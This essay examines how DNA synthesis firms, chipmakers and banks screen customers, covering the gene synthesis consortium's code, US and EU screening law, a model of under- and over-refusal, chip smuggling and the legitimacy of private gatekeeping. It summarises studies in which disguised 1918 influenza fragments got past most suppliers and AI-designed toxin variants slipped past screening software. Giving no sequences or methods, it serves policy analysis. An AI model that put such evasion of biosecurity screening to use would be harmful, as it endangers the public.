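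A few companies already checked their orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts. The program did not send sequences to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

Other companies soon had reasons to join. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with at least 85 per cent of the smallpox sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. Companies worried that they might help commit this crime by filling an ordinary order. In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have 78 letters of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters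 long, delivered to a house in London. The fragment posed very little danger, but the story showed that many suppliers did not always check what they were selling.

That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse. They also thought the smallpox law was badly made, so they wanted to lobby for clear regulation before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

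A group of German companies began drafting a code of conduct in 2008. Software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would examine the closest match. This method was thorough but expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method that checked orders automatically against a list of worrying sequences, with no human review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

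On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Their Harmonized Screening Protocol combined elements of the rival methods by requiring members to check orders against both a list of regulated pathogens and a public database. In the founding statement, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, GeneArt's chief executive said the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record". The common standard made it harder for members to undercut each other by checking less.

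### The code and the government's guidance

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), eight days after the consortium's launch. The final version followed in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, this was the first screening guidance from any national government.

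Eight days left little time for copying, so the resemblance between the two texts probably comes from years of shared discussion. The consortium's founders had consulted the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for more than three years, and a government working group had been studying the subject since June 2007. That group favoured voluntary guidance because officials could easily update it as the science changed and it required no new regulatory body. In 2006, an official advisory board had recommended that the government make common screening standards mandatory and tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. The government took up the funding idea only in 2024.

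The consortium's code and the draft guidance both called for checks on the sequence and the customer. The draft guidance covered only double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs (a base pair is one letter and its partner on the opposite strand), while the consortium promised to screen every gene order in full. The guidance later influenced the code. When the consortium published a revised protocol in January 2018, it said in an announcement carried by SynBioBeta (2018) that the revision would help members keep to the HHS guidance. Some later accounts therefore describe the protocol as a more detailed version of the guidance, although the first protocol came out before the draft guidance.

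### What happens to an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 letters from a member company. The company's software compares the whole sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and with at least one public databank such as GenBank. It also works out which proteins the DNA could produce and checks those, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein and a comparison of DNA alone may miss a dangerous gene.

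The consortium maintains the database, so its members jointly decide which organisms count as regulated pathogens, drawing largely on official lists. Each company chooses its own screening software, so two members can follow the same code and get different results for the same order. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the US framework of 2024 also let companies use commercial, open-source or in-house tools.

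For most genes, the supplier must also confirm the customer's identity and comply with national rules. The conditions are stricter for genes from regulated pathogens. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* quotes the protocol as limiting these to "*bona fide*" government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and industrial laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". The code does not specify how much proof a new biotechnology company with two employees and no publications must provide, so the supplier has to decide.

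If the software finds a worrying match, the company's own experts must judge whether it matters, as IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a match with a pathogen may come from a gene that has nothing to do with disease. Elegen, a consortium member, uses automated analysis and manual review to sort sequences into the consortium's risk levels, and may ask customers for more information, according to its own account in *Biosecurity Screening*.

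A university laboratory might explain that it is developing a vaccine and supply its biosafety approval. The company could then make the gene, ask more questions or refuse the order. Under the 2009 protocol, companies "reserve the right" to refuse any order and to notify the authorities about a potentially problematic one. The code clearly restricts who may receive genes from regulated pathogens, but in other doubtful cases it mostly allows companies to refuse rather than requiring them to.

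Reporting is also largely up to the company. HHS's 2010 guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, advised suppliers to take unresolved concerns to designated government contacts, but it was voluntary. Epstein and colleagues note that companies can find it hard to report a customer, since customers trust them with valuable intellectual property. The company has the least discretion over record-keeping, because it must keep its screening, customer and order records for at least eight years whatever the outcome.

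Some of these checks also help companies obey the law. The genomes of certain viruses are themselves select agents, so nobody in the United States may possess or transfer them without authorisation, and some DNA needs an export licence. A company that never looked at its orders could break these laws by accident, but the laws restrict particular materials and do not impose a general duty to screen.

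The consortium has limited means of checking whether members follow the code. A company must show that it can screen before it joins but does not have to pass another test later, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an American engineering biology organization. Members promise to follow the protocol, and outsiders mostly have to rely on that promise.

Another weakness of the code is that each member sees only its own orders, so a customer could split a purchase among several suppliers, just as a Chinese company could divide its chip rentals among several cloud providers. The Harvard biologist George Church saw this problem in 2004 and proposed a clearinghouse to look for related orders placed with different companies. The consortium's protocol harmonised what each company checks but did not create a clearinghouse.

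### What 80 per cent means

The common claim that the consortium's members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity comes from the founding statement of 2009. The five original companies gave the figure as their own share and did not explain how they had calculated it. They had an interest in a high number, because a code that covered most of the industry would make compulsory rules look less urgent.

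Press reports almost immediately changed what the figure measured. The day after the launch, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) described it as a share of the synthetic DNA market. The trade magazine GEN reported that the five companies produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. A company's share of capacity can differ from its share of sales or output. One with large, underused laboratories has a bigger share of capacity than of output, and one that charges high prices has a bigger share of sales than of output.

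The number also stayed the same despite a large change in membership. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, still gave the figure as approximately 80 per cent when describing a common screening mechanism. The industry outside the consortium may have grown just as quickly as the membership, but it seems more likely that people kept repeating the old figure. Either way, it is weak evidence about the market in 2026.

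Even an accurate figure for gene synthesis would leave out much of the DNA synthesis market. Many suppliers sell oligonucleotides, short strands that a laboratory can join into longer ones, and in the mid-2000s gene-length DNA was only a small part of the market. Laboratories can also print DNA themselves on benchtop machines, without sending each order to a supplier.

A share of capacity is also a poor measure of security, because even if members make four-fifths of the world's synthetic genes, someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier outside the code. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found that major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024 while smaller ones were inconsistent. Monrad and colleagues (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, use a more demanding measure in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply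 chain*. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies, whatever their size, to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### A test of the companies

In 2024, researchers linked to Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported such a test. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers. They reportedly did so for an organisation that did no laboratory biology. According to most accounts, 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the fragments.

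The result is alarming but limited. The researchers did not build the virus, and a single fragment could not have infected anyone. They disguised the orders, so the test shows little about how suppliers would treat an undisguised request for the same genes. The main figure also does not separate consortium members from other companies, so it cannot show how much difference the code made.

The test suggests that one check can fail because another has failed. A customer with no laboratory should have trouble buying a regulated pathogen's genes. But if the software finds nothing suspicious, the company probably has no reason to ask what the customer does or to start the strict customer check.

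### A test of the software

New dangerous sequences pose a different problem, because most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences. A protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and artificial intelligence can design proteins that should fold into much the same shape as a known toxin even though their sequences differ considerably.

Microsoft researchers and partners from the screening and DNA industries examined this risk in a 2025 *Science* paper. They used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. The researchers told the developers before publishing, and after repairs the programs reportedly caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none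 of the proteins, so the study could not establish how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder follow-up test, in which four recently repaired programs had to recognise fragments of designs instead of complete ones. Without further changes, two of the four reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA), which was better than the US framework asked for. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still sees an urgent need for other methods, because design tools will continue to improve and software that relies on similarity may not keep up.

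The *Science* paper offers encouraging evidence that developers can quickly fix a weakness once someone shows it to them. But the two software studies tested programs, whereas the MIT-linked study tested companies. A repaired program helps only if a company installs it, sets it up properly and acts on its warnings. The industry code's entry test would not show whether an existing member had done so.

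### Where the law stands

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires all DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. The United States has a new policy with penalties, but it applies only to buyers who receive federal research funding. Bills in Congress and a proposal in the EU would go further.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would companies have to screen? |
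|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Only to sell to federally funded life sciences researchers |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Not enacted | Yes |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Yes |
| UK screening guidance | Published in October 2024 | No |

American policy developed slowly. HHS (2023) extended its voluntary guidance to makers of benchtop machines and to customers. In April 2024, the White House science office issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, under which researchers who took federal money for the life sciences would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides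 or more. From October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 and try to detect several short orders that a customer could join into something dangerous.

President Trump interrupted this plan on 5 May 2025 with an executive order that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. The order also aimed to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated quarter of US work on human pathogens. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

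The new policy takes several decisions away from the companies. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards, verify screening tools and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also run mock attacks on suppliers and screening tools, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. A supplier that wants federally funded customers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a verified tool, check who the customer is and keep its records for at least eight years, the same period as in the consortium's code. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers, called Adherent Suppliers.

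Companies also have less choice about reporting and could no longer quietly drop a suspicious customer. The operators of verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.

The policy puts legal pressure mainly on buyers. A researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Suppliers may stay off the approved list, but they lose federally funded customers if they do. The policy therefore moves companies from an industry code towards a screening duty without directly ordering them to screen.

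The policy also requires new benchtop machines bought by funded researchers to refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the many machines already in laboratories can still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hopes companies will now screen all their customers, but he worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit, which a customer could spread over several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University questioned whether NIST will get enough money for so much work in so little time.

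Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, since running two procedures takes more effort and could lead to mistakes. A company that sells only to private customers has much less reason to screen. By not screening, it can charge less than a rival that does, the same competitive problem the consortium's founders faced in 2009.

This helps to explain why established DNA companies now ask for a law. In June 2026, leaders of American manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Larger companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

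Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. It was the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was already aiming for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will have to be reintroduced.

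An American law would have considerable influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them, and Mehta and Hopkins think the law could affect roughly half of all orders worldwide. The November policy has less influence because it covers only part of the American market.

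The EU proposal would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the Union to screen. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 in calling for checks on sequences and customers, but it carries no penalty and is less strongly tied to research funding than the American guidance.

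China has no national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part in the consortium and attest that they screen. The industry's own code is still the main screening standard for these suppliers' orders from customers outside the American funding system.

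## Why private screeners refuse too little or too much

A DNA company that turns down an order loses the sale. If it fills the order and the buyer misuses the DNA, most of the harm falls on other people. If it refuses an honest researcher, most of that loss also falls on other people. Chip sellers and cloud providers are in the same position. Private screening can therefore lead to under-refusal, where a firm serves customers it should refuse, or over-refusal, where it refuses customers it should serve. A simple model helps show when to expect each.

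### The firm's sums and society's

Suppose a firm has to fill or refuse an order. Let *p* be the probability that the order is illicit, given what the firm knows. Let *d* be the probability that the authorities discover an illicit sale and hold the firm responsible, and *F* the cost to the firm if they do, including fines, legal bills and lost business. Let *m* be the firm's profit on the sale. A firm that cares only about money refuses when the expected penalty exceeds the profit:

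*p* × *d* × *F* > *m*

For society, let *H* be the harm an illicit buyer would do with the product, and *B* the total benefit of serving an honest one, including the firm's profit. Refusal is the better choice when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

The firm refuses an order when *p* exceeds *m*/(*dF*), a threshold that does not depend on the harm *H* or the benefit *B*. Society would want it to refuse when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). The two thresholds are equal only if *dF* = *m* × (*B* + *H*)/*B*. To set the penalty at this level, a government would have to know *H* and *B*, which vary from order to order.

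Two hypothetical cases show how widely private screeners' decisions can differ. In one, a laboratory orders an inexpensive gene that resembles part of a dangerous virus. In the other, a small Singaporean company with Chinese founders wants to rent a few processors from a cloud provider that regards all such companies as suspect.

| | DNA order | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is illicit (*p*) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
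| Probability of detection (*d*) | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Penalty (*F*) | $5 million | $10 million |
| Firm's profit (*m*) | $50 | $2,000 |
| Harm if illicit (*H*) | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Benefit if honest (*B*) | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected penalty | $0.50 | $3,000 |
| **What the firm does** | Fills the order | Refuses the customer |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit | about $500 | about $50,000 |
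| **Better choice for society** | Refuse | Serve |

The DNA company would refuse only if the penalty exceeded $500 million. Few such companies have that much, and a court cannot collect more than a company has. The threat of later punishment is therefore almost useless when the chance of harm is tiny but the harm would be vast, even if the law sets severe penalties.

### The cost of checking

A firm can also check a buyer before it decides. Suppose the check costs *c* and reliably tells an honest buyer from an illicit one. Checking earns the firm more than filling the order blindly if *c* is below *p* × (*dF* − *m*), the expected penalty it avoids minus the expected profit it gives up on illicit sales. Checking must also earn more than refusing, so *c* must be below (1 − *p*) × *m*, the expected profit from honest buyers. The corresponding limits for society are *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) ×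 *B*.

Suppose it costs $200 to check the DNA order and $3,000 to check the cloud customer. Society would want both checks, since it would gain up to $500 from the first and avoid $5,000 of expected harm with the second. But the DNA company would pay at most 50 cents to avoid its expected penalty, so it fills the order without checking. The cloud provider would have to spend $3,000 to keep a customer worth $2,000, so it refuses the customer without checking.

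A profit-seeking firm will never spend more on checking a customer than it expects to earn from them. This puts small buyers at a disadvantage. The sale of a lithography machine for $150 million or more can cover the cost of almost any investigation, whereas a start-up's first chip order may not cover the hours it takes to resolve the warning signs on a 21-question form. Software lowers the cost of each check, but mainly for firms with enough orders to spread the software's price across.

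### Changing the penalty, the detection rate or the competition

A higher penalty makes every firm more cautious, including those that are already too cautious. Halving the cloud provider's penalty to $5 million would reduce its expected penalty to $1,500, and the provider would keep the customer. The DNA company's penalty would have to rise a hundredfold for the company to refuse the dangerous order. If one heavy penalty applied to all screening failures, the cloud provider could turn away the honest customer while the DNA company still filled the dangerous order.

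One solution is to punish a firm for failing to check properly, whatever the buyer later does, so that checking lowers the firm's risk. The American knowledge standard works partly like this, because a seller that investigated the warning signs and found no reason to suspect the buyer is in a much better legal position than one that did not look. But the firm may settle for the cheapest check that protects it in court. It also has a reason not to learn too much, because prosecutors would have to prove that it deliberately avoided the facts.

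Raising the detection rate *d* has the same effect on this firm as raising the penalty *F*, because only their product matters to it. Unlike fines, detection is not limited by the firm's wealth, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even if the authorities caught every illicit sale, the DNA company's expected penalty would be $5, still far less than its profit.

Competition lowers profits, so a firm loses less by refusing a customer. But it also makes it harder for the firm to charge for its checks, and honest customers may go elsewhere rather than wait to be checked. The founders of the gene synthesis consortium worried about this kind of undercutting.

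Rivals also reduce the effect of a refusal. If a refused buyer has a probability *s* of finding no other supplier, and *s* is the same for honest and illicit buyers, then *s* multiplies both sides of society's condition and cancels out. The right decision on each order therefore stays the same, but the stakes rise with *s*. At a true chokepoint *s* is close to 1, so a correct refusal prevents nearly all the harm and a mistaken one deprives an honest buyer of nearly all the order's benefit.

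### Smuggled chips as under-refusal

The best evidence that private screeners refuse too little comes from AI chips. Someone in the lawful supply chain usually has to sell a processor before it can be smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's AI computing power.

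Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle and got 700,000.

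The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide. The first route depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. That median is close to Epoch AI's number for the same year, but it is not independent support, because Epoch AI took much of its grey-market method from CNAS.

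Trade records show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These records are firmer evidence than a simulation, but they probably capture only smugglers who left a clear paper trail.

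Nvidia sells many processors to server makers and distributors, so a smuggled chip doesn't always mean that Nvidia's screening failed. Some of those sellers may have made reasonable decisions but been deceived by skilled liars. The estimates show how many chips got through, but a single large case is more useful for understanding why.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's processors. One was Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the defendants got a South-East Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping company then repacked servers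 in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors say most of it went to China, but the only figure they give is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, but the defendants had allegedly filled it with thousands of dummy servers. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the two, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors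 did not charge Super Micro itself.

If the allegations are true, people who brought in sales were deceiving colleagues whose job was to stop illegal ones. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the firm as one person. A penalty on the company would not necessarily have deterred the people making the sales. They faced penalties of their own, with up to 20 years in prison for the most serious charge, so they presumably thought detection unlikely. The dummies also fit the model's assumption about *c* badly, since an audit that an opponent can stage is unreliable however much the firm spends on it.

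Super Micro had already had trouble with export controls before this case (Gerut, 2026), and that experience evidently did not protect it. Its shares plunged the day after prosecutors announced the charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), and that drop may have hurt the company more than any regulator did.

### How large are the fines?

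Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in 12 months over smuggled chip technology. More than half came from Applied Materials, which had to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

That penalty was twice the value of the goods. Assume a seller makes a profit of 30 per cent on a sale. If it knows the sale is illegal, the fine makes the sale unprofitable once the chance of detection passes 15 per cent. But if the seller sees only a one-in-ten chance that the buyer is a smuggler, the expected fine is at most 20 per cent of the sale, even with certain detection, which is still less than the profit. Fines on this scale may deter companies from deliberate smuggling, but they give a seller little reason to turn away a customer who merely looks doubtful.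 Lost reputation, legal costs and the risk of prison strengthen the deterrent, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

### The price of a banned server

Prices in China are another indication of how well the controls work. Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight of the company's most powerful processors, is banned there. In late 2025 it cost about 4 million yuan (just under $600,000) in China and $500,000 in the United States. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported that by the end of April 2026 the price had risen to about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November. Later that month Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found servers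 on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

A small price gap would mean that smuggling was easy. In late 2025 the gap was fairly small, at less than a fifth of the American price, which supports the view that sellers and officials were then stopping few illicit purchases. Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the spring rise partly to the Super Micro prosecution, which frightened suppliers, and partly to strong Chinese demand. A week before the US government issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, the price had already reached $2.8 million, so the rule can hardly explain most of the increase, although buyers may have anticipated it.

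These are mostly asking prices and may overstate what anyone paid. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers by early December. Rents are better evidence of scarcity because customers were still renting. 方 also reports that B300 rents in China rose by almost 10 per cent from mid-November, while in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

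When the black-market price rises, brokers receive the extra money, so Nvidia's profit on a sale does not directly increase. But the higher price attracts more smugglers, which raises *p*, and gives them more to spend on disguises such as false paperwork. A broker who buys 100 servers at the American price of about $600,000 each and sells them in China for $3 million each makes about $240 million before expenses. By raising the price, successful enforcement therefore makes the remaining checks harder, and a firm that keeps its old procedures will probably let through a larger share of bad orders.

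### When a low estimate is convenient

A seller has to estimate *p* itself, and a low estimate lets it make the sale. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed some reports as "tall tales", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

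In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written statement to the committee, Huang (2026) said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This may well be true, but the law also covers what a seller had reason to know. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) considers the hearings a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies, and notes that the hearings did not establish how many chips had gone to China, including through the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

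Weak incentives are only one explanation for under-refusal. The suppliers that shipped disguised influenza fragments in the 2024 test may not have recognised them. In such a case, a heavier penalty helps only if it leads a company to buy better software.

### Banks and the customers they drop

Over-refusal is much harder to observe than under-refusal. A smuggled server may turn up in a Chinese data centre, but an honest company that was refused processors leaves no evidence for investigators. Nvidia's 51 per cent rule might be an example, since it counts Chinese customers regardless of what each of them does. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many honest companies the rule has shut out.

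Banks have screened customers for far longer than technology firms. They developed the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers, and governments punish them if they let criminals launder money. Banks have often responded by "de-risking", which means closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer companies, charities in war zones and small foreign banks.

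In 2013, for example, the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies because it was worried about the risk of crime in the sector as a whole. One of them was Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to relatives in a country with hardly any working banks. Dahabshiil took Barclays to court in London and won a temporary injunction.

Barclays had incentives similar to those of the imaginary cloud provider. A money-transfer account earns a bank little and is expensive to monitor, and one bad customer can bring an enormous fine. HSBC had reached a very costly settlement with the American authorities over weak anti-money-laundering controls the year before. The families in Somalia had far more to lose than Barclays had to gain, but Barclays did not bear their loss.

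The Dahabshiil case illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often banks make such mistakes. Counting closed accounts would not measure that either, because banks also close accounts that are merely unprofitable, and some of the customers they drop are laundering money.

Private screeners can also report too much. Banks must tell the authorities about suspicious transactions, and they risk much more by missing a real case than by sending a useless report, so a cautious bank reports whenever it is in doubt. A report that leads to no action was not necessarily wrong, since the police may lack staff or may need the information years later. But investigators cannot follow up every report, and a large number of weak ones can make the important ones harder to find. The new American DNA policy could have the same problem, because many of the flagged orders sent to federal authorities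 may be harmless.

### How far the comparison goes

The parallel with banks is closest for small customers. Like banks, cloud providers and foundries are penalized for serving a bad customer but bear little of the cost of losing a good one. They may also judge a company by its owners' nationality when a proper investigation would cost more than the account is worth. The parallel is weaker for large customers, because chokepoint firms can often charge high prices and a big order leaves plenty of profit to pay for checks. The greater danger with these customers is that the profit tempts firms to accept a poor explanation.

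A mistaken refusal does more damage when there are few suppliers. A person rejected by one bank can apply to others, though this helps little if they all fear the same fine. A chip designer rejected by TSMC may have nowhere comparable to go. But a government can supervise a few firms more closely than thousands of banks, and a firm that handles most of a market is more likely to notice when a customer splits an order.

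Banks can also compare a new customer with the many money launderers whom courts have convicted. Nobody has a comparable record of people who ordered DNA to start an epidemic, so a DNA company has to guess at *p*. In the worked example, the right decision depends on whether that probability is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

A bank or cloud provider can watch an account and close it later, so a cloud provider can start a doubtful customer on a small account and see how the customer uses the processors. But Nvidia and DNA synthesis companies have to make most of their decision before they ship.

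## Legitimacy: by what right a firm decides

Even a chokepoint firm that always refused the right customers might have no right to decide. A decision-maker is legitimate if the people it decides for have good reason to accept its decisions, including those they dislike. Legality is separate. Nvidia broke no known law when it told cloud providers to limit their Chinese business, but a provider in Singapore could reasonably ask why a chip designer should choose the provider's customers.

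### Authorisation, procedure and results

Political scientists usually judge legitimacy by who authorised a decision, how the decision-maker reached it and whether it works. In his work on the European Union, Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the consent of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether a decision-maker is open, competent and honest, and listens to the people concerned.

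A central bank draws on all of these sources of legitimacy. Voters do not choose its governor, but a legislature sets its goal, the bank publishes its reasons, and people put up with high interest rates if inflation comes down.

Chokepoint firms' claims to legitimacy are more uneven. ASML's export licences have fairly strong authorisation because an elected Dutch government decides on them, but officials never published the 2023 agreement behind the rules. The DNA consortium has a written code, but no legislature approved it, and the 2024 test with disguised influenza fragments casts doubt on the code's results. Nvidia's 51 per cent rule is weak in all these respects, since no public body is known to have approved it, Nvidia has not written it down, and nobody has shown what it achieves.

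Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak authorisation, and strong authorisation for poor results, but that good procedure cannot make up for either. Bad procedure can discredit both. This limits what a firm can do for its own legitimacy, because procedure is the easiest of the three for it to improve. If Nvidia published its rule, providers would find it easier to follow and criticise, but Nvidia would still have no mandate.

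### How private regulators gain and lose acceptance

The legal scholar Julia Black argues in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008) that regulators outside the state often have no legal mandate, so they need particular groups to accept them. A group may do so because the rules serve its interests, because it thinks they are right, or because it can hardly imagine doing without them. Some groups care most about whether a regulator respects the law or represents those affected, and others about whether it is fair or effective.

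A regulator may lose one group's support by satisfying another. Compulsory Fleet Intelligence may reassure members of Congress but make a foreign government less willing to rely on chips that report to an American company. Similarly, in the DNA industry's 2009 dispute over screening, the cheaper option suited customers who wanted low prices but did not satisfy the critics.

Black explains why people accept a regulator, which is a different question from whether they should. At a chokepoint, it is hard to tell whether they accept it at all. Members of an ordinary certification scheme can leave if they object to its rules, but a chipmaker that objects to ASML's conditions cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else. Its compliance therefore does not show that it thinks the conditions are fair.

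### The argument against private gatekeeping

The case against letting these firms decide has three premises:

1. Deciding who may use something that people cannot get elsewhere is public power.
2. Public power needs authorisation from the people subject to it.
3. Chokepoint firms have no such authorisation.

If these premises are all true, the firms have no right to decide who may use their products. But there is a serious objection to each.

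**Is refusing to sell an exercise of public power?** A business may normally choose its customers, a right the US Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). On this view, Nvidia exercises no more public power when it refuses a buyer than any other business does, because it made the chips and nobody else has a claim to them.

But the court limited this right to traders in an entirely private business who were not trying to create or keep a monopoly. English and American law had long required innkeepers and carriers to serve any traveller who could pay. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices charged by Chicago's grain warehouses. Nine firms controlled all 14 warehouses, and much of the grain from the western states had to pass through them.

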